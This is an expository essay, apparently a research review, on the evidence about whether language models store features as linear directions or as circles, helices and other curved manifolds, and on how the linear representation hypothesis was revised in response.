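For two days after Sunday, θ is 102.9 degrees. The new x is 0.623 × (−0.223) − (−0.782) × 0.975 = 0.623, and the new y is 0.623 × 0.975 + (−0.782) × (−0.223) = 0.782. These are the coordinates of Tuesday. Each formula multiplies numbers that depend on the starting day by numbers that depend on how many days to add. A network that works this way therefore needs its nonlinear parts to do the multiplication, even if it stores both sets of numbers linearly.

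Engels and colleagues used sparse autoencoders to search for features that are not single directions. A dictionary could represent a circular feature with a few entries that span its plane, but several would have to be active at once, which the sparsity penalty discourages. Training therefore tends to produce many entries spaced around the circle, with neighbours pointing in similar directions. The team linked entries whose cosine similarity was above a threshold, treated each connected group as a candidate feature, and rebuilt the activations from one group at a time to see what shape appeared. They found circles for days and months in both GPT-2, a small language model from 2019, and Mistral 7B, an open model with 7 billion weights. In GPT-2 they also found a circle for the years of the twentieth century.

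Real activations never meet the two conditions exactly, so the team replaced them with scores. One measures how much *a* reveals about *b* at the rotation that minimizes this, and the other measures how many points fit into a narrow band around a line. Out of 1,000 groups in GPT-2, the days ranked 9th, the months 28th and the years 15th. The team had already picked out these groups by eye, so the ranking tests the scores more than the search.

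Engels and colleagues wrote 49 prompts such as "Two days from Monday is" and 144 similar ones about months to test whether models use the circles. Mistral 7B answered 31 of the weekday prompts and 125 of the month prompts correctly, and Llama 3 8B answered 29 and 143. GPT-2 answered only 8 and 10 correctly despite having the circles, so a clear circle in a plot does not show that a model can calculate with it.

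They then took the activation at the word for the day, kept the five directions along which activations varied most, and fitted a linear probe to map these onto the ideal circle. To edit the day, they moved the point to another day's place on the circle and replaced everything outside the plane with its average over all prompts. In early layers of both larger models, this edit changed the answers almost as much as replacing the whole activation, and usually more than replacing all five directions. This is strong evidence that the plane contains the information these models use about the day.

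The plane from the dictionary also worked. The team measured Mistral's score for the original answer minus its score for the new one, so a more negative number means a stronger edit. At layer 8, the fitted circle averaged −2.58 and the dictionary's plane −2.01. With the same two probes at layer 6, the result was only 0.03 for the fitted circle but −2.32 for the dictionary's plane. The circle also seems to represent times between the days. Mistral places "very early on Monday" towards Sunday and "very late on Monday" towards Tuesday.

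A defender of single directions can accept all this and reply that calendars are unusual, because few concepts repeat in a cycle. Engels and colleagues also found few clear examples in their search, and they do not know why. They may have failed to interpret some groups, most such features may have more than two dimensions, the clustering may be too weak, or few such features may exist.

### Numbers on a helix

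Whole numbers are a less exotic concept, and Kantamneni and Tegmark (2025), in *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*, found circles there as well. They studied how GPT-J, Pythia-6.9B and Llama 3.1 8B add two numbers below 100. The activation for a number a combines a straight line with four circles, which they call a generalised helix:

activation ≈ C × [a, cos(2πa/T), sin(2πa/T), …], with T = 2, 5, 10 and 100

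Here C is a fixed grid of weights and T is the period after which a circle repeats. The circle with period 10 tracks the last digit, and the one with period 2 tracks whether the number is even.

The models appear to add by combining angles, as on a clock. Take 7 + 8. On the circle with period 10, each unit is 36 degrees, so 7 is at 252 degrees and 8 is at 288. These add up to 540 degrees, which is the same angle as 180, the position of 5, the last digit of 15. On the circle with period 100, each unit is 3.6 degrees, so the angles add up to 54 degrees, the position of 15.

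Kantamneni and Tegmark ran GPT-J on a sum with the wrong first number, then replaced an activation with one representing the correct number. They measured how much this raised the model's score for the correct answer. The full activation raised the score by 8.34, the nine-term helix by 7.21, the nine directions with the most variation by 6.13, and a nine-term polynomial by 3.09. A helix fitted to the numbers in shuffled order had no causal effect, so the formula's flexibility alone does not explain the result.

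On three of five further tasks, including multiplying by 1.5, the directions with the most variation did better than the helix, so the models probably store something about numbers that the formula omits.

Someone committed to single directions could describe the helix as nine linear features, much as Nanda and colleagues redescribed the Othello board. This would be accurate but require labels like cos(2πa/10), which nobody would try unless they already suspected a circle. A researcher who looked only for a number's size would find the straight part of the helix and could easily stop there.

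### Why a network would bend a line

In *The Origins of Representation Manifolds in Large Language Models*, Modell, Rubin-Delanchy and Whiteley (2025) plotted Mistral's circles of days and months in three dimensions instead of two. They found that the circles are less flat than they first appeared, because they rise and fall along the third dimension.

One theory is that networks bend their representations so that later layers, which read activations mainly through weighted sums, can do more with them. Suppose a property z runs from 0 to 1. If a network stores only z, a weighted sum can recover it but cannot pick out the middle of the range. If the network stores (z, z²), the points lie on a curve, and the weighted sum z − z² is 0 at both ends and 0.25 in the middle. Nonlinear mixing in the brain has the same advantage. This theory gives a reason to expect both curves and successful linear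 probes.

Modell and colleagues also worked out when distance along a curve matches distance between the values it represents. They scale each feature's representation to length one and assume that the cosine between the representations of two nearby values is some function g(d²), where d is the distance between the values. Two vectors of length one are √(2 − 2 × cosine) apart. Since g(0) = 1, a small step has a length of about √(−2g′(0)) × d, where g′(0), the slope of g at zero, is negative. The length along the curve is the sum of many small steps, so it is a constant multiple of the distance between the values. The straight-line distance across a bend is not. For the years in GPT-2, the order along the curve matched the calendar with a rank correlation above 0.99.

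The models discussed so far are small, and a defender could reasonably ask whether larger ones behave the same way. Gurnee, Ameisen and colleagues (2026), including Olah, address this question in *When Models Manipulate Manifolds*. They studied how Claude 3.5 Haiku, a commercial model from Anthropic, determines where to end a line in fixed-width text. The model has to count the characters since the last line break, compare the count with the width, and check whether the next word fits.

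A linear probe explained 98.5% of the variation in the count, but the model stores the count along a curve rather than in a single direction. When Gurnee and colleagues averaged the activations for each count from 1 to 150, the averages traced a twisting curve, and six dimensions captured 95% of its variation. Moving the activation to another count's place within those six dimensions changed whether the model ended the line. Attention heads rotate this curve relative to a similar curve for the line width, so that the two match when the edge is near. A single direction would not keep neighbouring counts distinct enough for this, and 150 separate directions would use more dimensions than needed.

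So a high score from a linear probe is poor evidence that a feature is one-dimensional. But the case is also a success for dictionaries. The team first tried probes and edits without using dictionary features, and made little progress because they were probing for quantities that the model does not represent cleanly. They found the curve after noticing ten features that were each active over a range of counts. They regard the features and the curve as two descriptions of the same thing. The curve is simpler, but it takes a lot of work to find and is hard to define for concepts without a numerical scale.

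### Dictionaries and straight-line steering on curved features

Bhalla, Fel and colleagues (2026), in *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?*, generalise the usual picture by treating an activation as a sum of points on several manifolds. If every manifold is a straight ray, this reduces to the linear representation hypothesis. A dictionary can then handle a manifold in three ways:

- It can capture the manifold with a small, fixed group of entries that are active for every value.
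- It can tile the manifold, with each entry active over its own stretch.
- It can dilute the manifold across many redundant entries, some of which respond to a narrow range and others to a broad one.

In practice the team mostly found dilution, so a researcher who inspects one entry at a time will rarely notice a manifold. Dilution would also explain why autoencoders trained from different starting points learn different dictionaries, since many sets of entries can cover the same curve equally well.

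Bhalla and colleagues describe manifolds as ubiquitous in language models, which is more than their evidence shows. They chose concepts that vary continuously, such as age, temperature and colour, and wrote sentences in which little else changed. If activations respond smoothly to temperature at all, they have to trace some curve under those conditions. The researchers are cautious about the word "manifold", calling it partly convention and "partly hope". Whether the curve's bends matter depends on what happens when someone edits the activations.

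In *Manifold Steering Reveals the Shared Geometry of Neural Network Representation and Behavior*, Wurgaft, Rager and colleagues (2026) gave Llama 3.1 8B questions about days, months, letters and ages, averaged the activations for each answer, and fitted a smooth curve through the averages. They then moved an activation from one answer to another in 50 steps, either along the curve or in a straight line. Along the curve from Monday to Thursday, the model's preferred answer passed through Tuesday and Wednesday in order. Along the straight line, the preferred answer jumped between days that are not neighbours, and near the midpoint the model sometimes favoured unrelated words.

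A possible reason is that no day lies at the midpoint between Monday and Thursday in the idealised week. That midpoint is (0.05, 0.22), less than a quarter of the way from the centre to the circle of days. The distance measurements fit the same pattern. For ages, distance along the curve correlated at 0.999 with how much the model's output changed, compared with 0.36 for straight-line distance. Straight-line distance did much better for weekdays, correlating at 0.89, compared with 0.99 for distance along the curve.

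Adding a single vector ends at the same place as following the curve, so a researcher who only wants the model to answer "Thursday" can still use a single vector. The curve matters for anyone who wants the values in between, and fitting one requires knowing the order of the values beforehand.

Two other papers report new shapes. *Sky sphere representation in language models* (2026) reports that language models arrange stars and constellations on a sphere. Earlier finds were flat, like maps of continents, or one-dimensional curves. *The Shape of Beliefs* (2026) examines how models represent the mean and the spread of a set of numbers. Together, these representations form a curved surface, which the researchers could not rebuild by adding a curve for the mean to a curve for the spread. This is a bigger problem for the directions view than a circle is, because it casts doubt on whether the parts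 of an activation add up. So far the finding covers only numerical tasks.

### Symbols that a network keeps apart by size

In *Recurrent Neural Networks Learn to Store and Generate Sequences using Non-Linear Representations*, Csordás, Manning and colleagues (2024) found a feature that, unlike those described so far, does not occupy an identifiable part of activation space. They trained gated recurrent networks, an older design that reads one symbol at a time and stores its entire memory in a single list of numbers. The networks read up to nine random symbols from an alphabet of 30, then had to repeat them in order. The smallest network repeated 95% of sequences perfectly, and most of the larger ones made almost no mistakes.

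The smallest networks use the same direction for a symbol wherever it occurs and mark its position by size. Suppose that a is (1, 0) and b is (0, 1), and that the first symbol counts fully, the second at a tenth and the third at a hundredth. The memory of "a b a" is then

(1, 0) + 0.1 × (0, 1) + 0.01 × (1, 0) = (1.01, 0.1)

The largest part of (1.01, 0.1) is an a, so the network outputs a and subtracts (1, 0), which leaves (0.01, 0.1). The largest part is now a b, so the network outputs b and subtracts (0, 0.1), which leaves (0.01, 0), an a. Csordás and colleagues compare this to peeling an onion.

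No weighted sum of the two coordinates directly identifies the second symbol. In this example, the first coordinate is 0, 0.01, 1 or 1.01 if the second symbol is b, and 0.10, 0.11, 1.10 or 1.11 if it is a. The two cases alternate along the line, so no single cut-off separates them. The second coordinate doesn't help, because the two coordinates always add up to 1.11.

Csordás and colleagues expected to find separate directions for each position and turned to the onion only after that idea failed. They compared three ways of editing a stored sequence, based on separate directions for each symbol, separate directions for each pair of neighbouring symbols, and the onion. The onion edit adds the difference between the new and old symbols, multiplied by a scale that depends on the position. The table gives the share of edits that produced exactly the intended sequence.

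| Numbers in memory | Directions for symbols | Directions for pairs | Onion |
|---|---|---|---|
| 48 | 0% | 1% | 83% |
| 64 | 0% | 1% | 87% |
| 128 | 1% | 54% | 89% |
| 256 | 18% | 97% | 91% |
| 512 | 91% | 100% | 95% |
| 1,024 | 100% | 100% | 94% |

The onion edit works even in the large networks, which do have separate directions, so its success alone is weak evidence that a network lacks them. The better evidence is that linear edits almost never work in the smallest networks. These failures are unlikely to come from a weak search, because the linear method succeeded on networks of the same size that did not receive their own previous output as input.

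The obvious objection is that the networks in the table with enough room learned directions. Csordás and colleagues also say that the onion suits only memories that a network reads in a fixed order, and that they did not look for it in transformers, the design behind current language models. Still, a large language model may have far more features than dimensions, so it could also be short of room.

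*High-Probability Guarantees for Linear Accessibility in Feature Superposition* (Vompa, 2026) gives a more general reason to expect features to be directions. A small error in a linear code causes only a small error in the value read from it. In a discontinuous code, such as a list of which features are active, one wrong entry can change the meaning completely, and such codes are hard to learn with ordinary training. The argument is weaker against the onion, which varies smoothly with the size of each symbol. Networks learned it repeatedly, even when they stored their numbers at low precision.

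### Where linear methods fall short

Some of the evidence comes from researchers who used linear methods and found that they worked unevenly. In *On Linear Representations and Pretraining Data Frequency in Language Models*, Merullo, Smith and colleagues (2025) studied factual relations, such as the one between a country and its capital. A relation counts as linear here if one fixed formula, o ≈ Ws + b, converts the activation s for the country into the activation o for the capital. This is a looser standard than a single direction, because the formula can stretch and rotate s as well as shift it.

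The researchers estimated each formula from eight examples and used it to edit the model's answers. The share of successful edits correlated with how often the two terms appeared together in the training data (0.82). On average, edits worked more than 90% of the time once the pairs in a relation had appeared together about 1,000 times in the training data for OLMo-7B, 2,000 times for GPT-J and 4,000 times for the smaller OLMo-1B. How far training had progressed made little difference in the OLMo models.

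This limits the linear hypothesis but does not show that rare relations have some other shape. Models are also less accurate on rare facts, and in the final models the edits' success rate was on average within 11 percentage points of the models' accuracy. Only two of the 24 relations clearly broke this pattern. For the constellation that a star belongs to, OLMo-7B was right 84% of the time, but edits worked only 44% of the time. Merullo and colleagues leave open how the model recalls these facts. A spherical map of the sky is one possibility, since a star's constellation depends on its position.

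Steering is also less reliable than its best-known examples suggest. In *Analysing the Generalisation and Reliability of Steering Vectors*, Tan, Chanin and colleagues (2024) tested steering in two chat models on 40 sets of multiple-choice questions about behaviour. For each behaviour, they subtracted the average activation for one answer from the average for the other, then added the result to the model's activations at different strengths. Steering hardly changed many of the behaviours. In several sets, it shifted the model away from the intended answer on nearly half of the questions. Some of the variation depended on whether the intended answer was labelled A or B, even though the team had randomised the labels.

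Tan and colleagues also offer explanations other than nonlinear features. The data may have been too poor, or one behaviour in the questions may correspond to several in the model. In *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models*, Joschka Braun (2025) looked for the cause in the activations of Llama 2 7B across 36 of these behaviours. Steering worked better where the differences between paired activations pointed the same way, and where the activations for the two answers separated clearly along the steering direction.

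Joschka Braun concludes that steering fails when a straight direction approximates the behaviour poorly, and suspects that nonlinear representations are the cause. The measurements support the conclusion better than the suspicion, because scattered differences could also come from a mixture of several linear features. In one of the thesis's examples, the answers overlap along the steering direction, but another linear classifier separates them fairly well, so the problem may be how researchers choose the direction.

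A concept can need several directions without being curved. One example is refusal, a model's tendency to decline requests, which earlier work had described as a single direction. In *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models than a Single Direction*, Joad, Hawasly and colleagues (2026) calculated a direction for each of 11 categories, from unsafe requests to questions with missing information. Typical cosines between these directions were 0.4 to 0.6, or angles of roughly 53 to 66 degrees. *The Geometry of Refusal in Large Language Models* (2025) also reports several independent directions.

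Yet Joad and colleagues found that all 11 directions had nearly the same effect on how often a model refused, and differed mainly in the style of the refusal. *Minionese* (2026) describes refusal as effectively one-dimensional across languages. The linear hypothesis also predicts independent directions if "refusal" names several features. The result is evidence against the idea that each concept people name has exactly one direction, but it does not otherwise weaken the case for directions.

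### How common the exceptions are

Most published findings are of single directions. Lee and colleagues' table of the evidence has twelve entries for linear representations, covering features as different as sentiment, truthfulness, political perspective and book release dates. It has five for other shapes, including a spiral for the periodic table in Llama 3 70B, so the exceptions are not confined to the smallest models.

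Most of the linear findings come from methods that search only for directions, so the tally partly reflects the tools. Even the search that found the circles may have missed others. Engels and colleagues grouped dictionary entries that point in similar directions, but Bhalla and colleagues found that entries for the same manifold need not do so. Bhalla and colleagues instead grouped entries that are active together unusually often or unusually rarely, and recovered both known manifolds and new ones. Neither team estimated what share of a model's features are curved, or how much of its behaviour depends on them.

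## Whether the linear hypothesis absorbed the exceptions or was redefined

The circular representation of weekdays refutes the linear representation hypothesis only if the hypothesis requires every feature to be a single direction. In July 2024, replying to Engels and colleagues, Olah wrote that his team's definition had mixed two claims, and that the one about single directions mattered less. Sympathetic readers will see this as researchers learning from an anomaly, while critics will see it as changing the claim to avoid the evidence.

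The philosopher of science Imre Lakatos proposed a test for such cases. He thought researchers always protect their central claims by adjusting the assumptions around them, and he did not object to this. He called an adjustment progressive if it led to new predictions and some of them came true, and degenerating if it only accommodated what people already knew. When Uranus strayed from the path that Newton's theory predicted, astronomers kept the theory and supposed that an unseen planet was pulling on Uranus. In 1846 they found Neptune close to where the calculations had put it. They tried the same move when Mercury strayed, but nobody ever found the planet they proposed, which they called Vulcan.

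### What Olah kept

Olah's reply appeared as a note in Anthropic's July 2024 updates. It separated two ideas that the definition in *Toy Models of Superposition* had combined, that features are one-dimensional and that they behave linearly in the mathematical sense. Olah kept the second idea and gave it two conditions:

- **Composition as addition.** When several features are present, their representations add up.
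- **Intensity as scaling.** Making a feature stronger multiplies its representation by a larger number and changes nothing else.

His reason was practical. If some features have several dimensions, most interpretability methods need little change, and the work might even get easier. But if features do not add and scale, he wrote, "it's back to the drawing board", because researchers would no longer know how to think about a network's weights, among many other things.

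Olah also admitted that *Toy Models of Superposition* had promised an appendix on multidimensional features that the team never published. This supports both readings. The team had seen the problem by 2022, so Engels and colleagues did not force the idea on them, but readers had only the narrower definition for two years.

There is better evidence that the team took the problem seriously early. In Anthropic's *Circuits Updates — May 2023* (2023), Olah and Josh Batson described a toy network whose features sat at equal distances around a circle, like detectors for curves at different angles. For an input at angle θ with strength m, the feature at angle φ had this value:

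m × cos((φ − θ) / ℓ) if φ is within 90ℓ degrees of θ, and 0 otherwise

The length scale ℓ sets how finely the network has to tell angles apart. A feature 45 degrees from the input has 71% of full strength if ℓ is 1 and none if ℓ is a third. When ℓ is 1, a flat circle is enough, because a weighted sum of m cos θ and m sin θ followed by a ReLU gives every value exactly. At smaller scales, this sum no longer gives every value exactly. Olah and Batson reported that the network could break the circle into discrete units, and suggested that these might be what people mean by features. They called the results extremely preliminary and suspected that the finest divisions were a failure of training. A year before the weekday circles, they were already asking how networks represent continuous features, though they leaned towards an answer that kept features discrete.

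### A circle can pass and an onion fails

On the circle of days, Tuesday is at (0.62, 0.78). At half strength it would be at (0.31, 0.39), which is at the same angle and so still means Tuesday. If the layer stores plurality along a third dimension, adding plurality changes neither of the first two numbers. The circle can therefore meet both conditions, as long as a day's strength corresponds to its distance from the centre.

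The conditions still restrict what shapes are possible. No two values can lie on the same line out from the centre, because strengthening one would turn it into the other, so a change of meaning has to be a change of angle. Olah describes such a feature as an infinite, continuous collection of one-dimensional features, one for each point on the curve. A researcher who looks for Tuesday alone will therefore find a direction for it, which is why he thinks the older evidence from probes and steering still counts.

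However, the days do not combine as separate features would. Monday plus Thursday is (0.10, 0.43), the point for midnight between Tuesday and Wednesday at a little under half strength. Addition works for combining a day with other features, but not with another day, so researchers have to decide what counts as a single feature before applying the test. Olah suggests looking for continuity, such as a place for "midnight on Tuesday" between two days, but he offers no firm rule.

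The onion representation that Csordás and colleagues found in small recurrent networks fails the condition that scaling a feature's vector changes only the feature's intensity. With the scales used earlier, the symbol a is at (1, 0) if it comes first in the sequence and at (0.1, 0) if it comes second. Multiplying the first vector by 0.1 should give a weaker a in first place, but it gives a full-strength a in second place, because these networks use scale for position. The symbols' contributions do add up, so composition as addition alone would not exclude the onion.

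A defender of the linear hypothesis could relabel the feature. In the sequence "a b a", the first coordinate is 1.01, the sum of the scales at which a occurs. That sum has a direction and scales, so it could be called a linear feature. A nonlinear representation of distance can likewise be called a linear representation of squared distance. Olah's conditions therefore exclude the onion only if researchers first agree that the features are symbols at positions. Given that agreement, some trained networks violate the conditions, so the revised definition does rule something out.

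Olah ends the note by doubting that his definitions will last, and recommends *Proofs and Refutations*, Lakatos's book on how mathematicians change theirs. The book's main example is Euler's formula for solids, corners − edges + faces = 2. A cube gives 8 − 12 + 6 = 2, but a cube with a cube-shaped hollow inside gives 16 − 24 + 12 = 4. One response is to declare that the hollow cube is not a proper solid, which Lakatos called monster-barring. A better one is to find the step of the proof that fails. The proof involves removing one face and flattening the rest onto a table, which is impossible with the hollow cube, so mathematicians learn which solids the formula covers and why. Olah's revision resembles the better response, since he identified which part of the old definition the circle didn't fit and asked whether the field's methods depended on that part. But a proof shows exactly which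 assumptions a theorem depends on, whereas Olah was making a judgement that most methods could do without single directions.

### What people had believed

How much Olah gave up depends on what researchers had believed before. Lewis Smith, who worked on interpretability at Google DeepMind but was writing in a personal capacity, tried to specify those beliefs a few days after the July updates in *The 'strong' feature hypothesis could be wrong* (2024). In the essay, the weak form of the linear representation hypothesis covers "some or many" of the features that networks use, and the strong form covers "all (or the vast majority of)" them.

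Lee and colleagues restate the strong form without the words in brackets, as a claim about all features, so a single circular feature refutes it. Smith's version allows a few such exceptions and is false only if they are common, and nobody has measured how common they are.

Smith also identified a separate assumption in work on sparse autoencoders, that each direction stands for something a person can understand in isolation. Together with the strong form, it implies that a long enough list of features would completely describe a model. Smith doubted this for two reasons. If a network represents three colours and three shapes with six features, a large dictionary might instead learn nine, one for each coloured shape, and so hide how the network works. A network that plays chess may also follow the rule for moving knights without containing a feature for the rule. Olah's revision broadens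 the shapes that a feature can take, so it doesn't answer the objection that some knowledge may not be stored as features at all.

In a later review of *The ‘strong’ feature hypothesis could be wrong*, Smith decided that the title should have called the hypothesis wrong. Smith also recalled that the strong view had been extremely widespread and influential in interpretability, though people very rarely spelled it out, and thought it had since become much less common. This is one participant's recollection, and Smith was also assessing their own prediction. The essay offers some indirect support, because it assumed that readers would recognise the view from a brief description and treated it politely, as one would when readers are likely to hold it. *Zoom In* had also proposed something close to the view in writing, as a speculative claim.

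If few people wrote the strong view down, few had to retract it. In that case, the published record can't show how many researchers dropped the view because the circles refuted it and how many never held it.

### Versions that a result could refute

The weak form has the opposite problem. A single clear case, such as a direction for plurals, proves that some features are directions, and no number of failures can then disprove the claim. Lee and colleagues complain that its defenders can dismiss any counterexample as not one of the "some". They add that the object of study keeps changing, since each new model has a new activation space.

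Their remedy is to make every claim about one model, one location in it, one feature and one set of data. The researcher also chooses a measure of error and a tolerance ε. The network represents the feature linearly if some weights W and constants b satisfy

average error of (W × activation + b) ≤ ε

In Othello-GPT, for example, if error is the share of squares the probe gets wrong and ε is 1%, the labels "mine", "yours" and "empty" pass, while "black", "white" and "empty" fail. The two results no longer seem to conflict, because they concern different features.

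Lee and colleagues also distinguish between forming a representation and using it. A probe can show that a representation has formed, but showing that it is used takes an edit that changes the output as predicted. In Baldwin's Othello players, a probe finds a representation of the player's favourite corner, but editing it only partly has the predicted effect.

The definition is clear, but it doesn't match Lee and colleagues' own list of exceptions. They count the weekday circle as a counterexample to linear representation, yet an idealised version of the circle passes their test with no errors. A probe can score each day using that day's own coordinates as the weights. Tuesday's point then scores 1 for Tuesday, 0.62 for Monday and for Wednesday, and less for the other days. The right day always gets the highest score. The onion still fails, because no weighted sum identifies the second symbol.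 Olah's definition gives the same results in these two cases, although Lee and colleagues arrived at theirs as critics.

The bigger loss is generality. Researchers can't use a finding about plurals in one layer of one model to predict what they will find in the next model, whereas the original hypothesis gave them an idea of where to look. Lee and colleagues leave open why some combinations of model, layer, feature and data are linear and others are not. They also describe a mismatch that any general theory would have to explain. The mathematical arguments for linear representation cover only the last layer, where the model turns its activation into a prediction of the next word, but experiments find the clearest linear representations in the middle layers.

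Another difficulty is that "linear" refers to several things. Yao, Li and Liu (2026), in *The Linear Representation Hypothesis Needs a Group Action*, argue that the hypothesis is a family of claims, which differ in what stands for a feature:

| Version | What stands for the feature | Where researchers use it |
|---|---|---|
| Displacement | A fixed step between activations | Word analogies, steering |
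| Decoding | The weights of a sum that reads the feature | Linear probes |
| Superposition | A direction that contributes to the whole activation | Sparse autoencoders |
| Subspace | A plane or larger flat space | Circles of days and months |

A step and a set of probe weights are easy to confuse because a computer stores both as a list with one number per neuron. But they behave differently when the units change. In the invented layer for singular and plural words, the step was (3, 0, 4) and the probe's weights were (0.6, 0, 0.8), which point in the same direction. Suppose someone doubles the output of neuron 1 and halves every weight applied to it, so that the network still computes the same thing. The step becomes (6, 0, 4), and the probe's weights have to become (0.3, 0, 0.8) to give the same reading of 5. The cosine between them falls from 1 to 0.81. So when researchers report that a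 probe and a steering vector agree, the agreement depends on a choice of units that they seldom mention.

Yao and colleagues find this kind of slippage in a well-known study of refusal. Andy Arditi and colleagues calculated one vector and used it in two ways. When they added it to activations, its length affected the result. When they removed its direction from activations, only the line it lies on mattered. Both edits worked, and Arditi and colleagues reported both as evidence for a single refusal direction. Yao and colleagues accept each result but think the combined conclusion is stronger than either supports.

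Yao and colleagues argue that all this does more than rename assumptions researchers already make, because it can turn a vague disagreement into one that people can settle. For example, some researchers reported that unrelated concepts lie at right angles, and others answered that almost any two vectors do in a space with thousands of dimensions. The dispute is then about which way of measuring angles supports the claim.

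The same approach helps with the circle. The displacement version requires "the next day" to be one fixed step. The step is (−0.38, 0.78) from Monday to Tuesday but (0, −0.87) from Thursday to Friday, so this version fails. The decoding version holds, as we saw from the seven scores. Yao and colleagues regard circles as compatible with linearity because a plane is a linear object, just as a line is. Engels and colleagues and their critics could therefore both be right, about different versions of the hypothesis.

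### How much room linear storage leaves

Some versions of the linear hypothesis require more of a network than others. For Elhage and colleagues, one advantage of linear representations was that later layers can read them with weighted sums. In *How Many Features Can a Language Model Store*, Garg, Kleinberg and Peng (2026) show that storing features linearly and reading them linearly are different requirements, and calculate what a network needs to meet the second.

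The number of neurons a layer needs to store m features, with at most k active at once, depends on how later layers read them. If later layers could use any method, a number proportional to k × log(m/k) would be enough. If they have to use weighted sums, a number proportional to k² × log m is enough, and the layer needs nearly that many.

The square comes from interference. Suppose that each active feature can shift another feature's reading by up to μ. In the worst case k of them push the same way and the total error is kμ, so keeping it below ε requires μ to be no larger than ε/k. Among m random directions in a space with d dimensions, the largest overlap is roughly √(log m / d). Setting this equal to ε/k gives

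d ≈ k² × log m / ε²

up to a constant factor. The harder part of the proof shows that no cleverer arrangement does much better. Going from 10 active features to 100 therefore multiplies the neurons needed by roughly 50 to 100, compared with about 10 if the reading can be nonlinear. Increasing the total number of features is much cheaper. Going from a million to a trillion only doubles the number of neurons.

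This makes superposition more plausible, because a layer can in principle hold exponentially more features than it has neurons and still let the next layer read them with weighted sums. Adding a ReLU and an adjustable constant to those sums, as real neurons do, doesn't help much. But the theorem shows only that this is possible, and a network might not do it. Like the toy models, the theorem also assumes that features are single directions, so it is not evidence that they are. And it covers the worst case, whereas in practice some of the interference would cancel.

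Garg and colleagues also show that unrelated features do not have to be nearly at right angles, as is commonly assumed. Suppose that "cat" has the direction (1, 0) and "happy" has (0.8, 0.6), about 37 degrees apart. A readout with weights (1, −1.33) responds to "cat" but not to "happy", and one with weights (0, 1.67) does the reverse. Each set of weights only has to be at right angles to the other feature's direction. Olah had given near-right angles as a sufficient condition for features to add, while noting that the true requirement was weaker and more complicated.

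### What the revised view predicted

So far, Olah's revision has explained circles that people already knew about. To pass Lakatos's test, it must also predict something new, and the best candidate is in an aside in the July 2024 note. Olah pointed out that neighbouring values on a curve have nearly the same direction, which is a problem if later layers read them with weighted sums and need to tell them apart. He suspected that networks would therefore bend these curves through more dimensions than their basic shape requires. A plot might show a clean circle in the first few dimensions and apparent noise in the rest, but that noise could be essential for telling neighbouring values apart.

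A small calculation shows what to look for. Place each angle θ on a flat circle, at (cos θ, sin θ), or on a curve in five dimensions, at

(1, √2 cos θ, √2 sin θ, √2 cos 2θ, √2 sin 2θ) / √5

The table gives the cosine between the vectors for two values.

| Angle between the values | Flat circle | Curve in five dimensions |
|---|---|---|
| 0° | 1 | 1 |
| 36° | 0.81 | 0.65 |
| 72° | 0.31 | 0 |
| 108° | −0.31 | −0.25 |
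| 144° | −0.81 | 0 |
| 180° | −1 | 0.20 |

On the five-dimensional curve, similarity falls faster between neighbouring points, so they are easier to tell apart. But similarity then drops below zero and rises again. A curve like this has ripples when drawn in three dimensions.

In their October 2025 study of line breaks in Claude 3.5 Haiku, Gurnee and colleagues report that Olah had predicted such ripples and that Liv Gorton then observed them in InceptionV1's curve detectors, the same neurons that *Zoom In* had counted as separate features. They found ripples again in Haiku's count of the characters in a line. The similarities between counts go from positive to negative and back, whether one compares the average activations, the probes or the dictionary features. The rise and fall that Modell and colleagues saw in the circles of days and months fits the same pattern.

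This looks like a successful prediction, but the pattern was not entirely new, because people had already seen ripples in the way GPT-2 represents the position of a word. The prediction also does not follow from the two conditions that Olah kept. He derived it from the idea that networks need to read features with weighted sums, which he had considered as a third condition but left out because he was unsure of it. Gurnee and colleagues also produced ripples without a neural network, by simulating 100 points on a sphere in six dimensions, each attracting its nearest neighbours and repelling the rest. The ripples are evidence that networks pack many distinguishable values into few dimensions, but someone who believed that and rejected the rest of the linear hypothesis could also have predicted them.

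Other results in the study bear more directly on addition. Gurnee and colleagues first found one attention head that compares the count with the line width. They predicted that there had to be others, because a head can only output weighted combinations of its inputs and so cannot bend a curve much by itself. They then found several heads, each most sensitive to a different distance from the edge. The first head gives similar outputs for 5 and 17 characters remaining, but the sum of the heads' outputs separates all the distances. The prediction, which depends on contributions adding up, was correct. The team made and checked it within its own project, and it concerned one mechanism in one model.

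In the last step of the task, the model adds two curved features, the room left on the line and the length of the next word, which it represents in nearly separate spaces. Gurnee and colleagues added up the average vectors for every pair of values and found that a flat boundary separates the pairs where the word fits from those where it doesn't. On real text, the same boundary ranked a place that needed a line break above one that didn't 91% of the time. Curved features can therefore combine by addition in a commercial model, though the mean and spread in *The Shape of Beliefs* appear to be an exception.

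The idea that scaling represents intensity has less support. Gurnee and colleagues adopt Olah's definition in a footnote and suggest that distance from the centre reflects the model's confidence in its count. However, their main experiments either swap one count for another or delete the whole space that holds the counts. These edits show that the model uses the curve, but they do not test whether a point halfway to the centre represents the same count with less confidence.

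The older view also hindered the people who held it, since the team first used probes to look for single directions and had little success. Gurnee and colleagues describe a list of separate features as true but subject to a "complexity tax", because it breaks one simple shape into many pieces. *Chasing the Counting Manifold in Open LLMs*, T-Tech's follow-up on openly available models, also found dictionary features that each respond to a limited range of positions. It adds that automatically generated labels often miss what these features do in counting, so a researcher who read only the labels could easily overlook the curve.

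### Learning or retreat

The case that researchers moved the claim begins with the Othello experiments. In May 2023 Anthropic's updates called them perhaps the strongest evidence yet for the linear hypothesis "from a Popperian perspective", meaning that the hypothesis had survived a risky prediction. The same passage defined the hypothesis as the claim that directions represent features. If the Othello result counted in favor of that claim, the discovery of circular features a year later should have counted against it. Instead, Olah said that the important claim had been a different one, and that most work could continue with little change. His new conditions allow the known exceptions in language models, and the clearest case they exclude comes from small networks of an older design. The successful prediction about ripples came from an idea he had left out of the definition.

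The defence can accept most of these facts. The Othello researchers flipped discs by adding vectors, which tests whether features add, not whether each one has a single dimension. So the evidence had always supported the claim that Olah kept. He made the change in public, admitted that the earlier writing was confusing, and named a result that would force the field to start over. The same group then spent considerable effort on a curved feature in a commercial model, where it found extra heads it had predicted and two curves that add. A group that only wanted to protect its methods would have little reason to publish a case in which a probe for a single direction scored 98.5% and was still misleading. Others have also built on the idea. *Belief manifolds and how to steer along them* argues that edits that follow a feature's curve could be more precise and have fewer side effects than straight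 ones.

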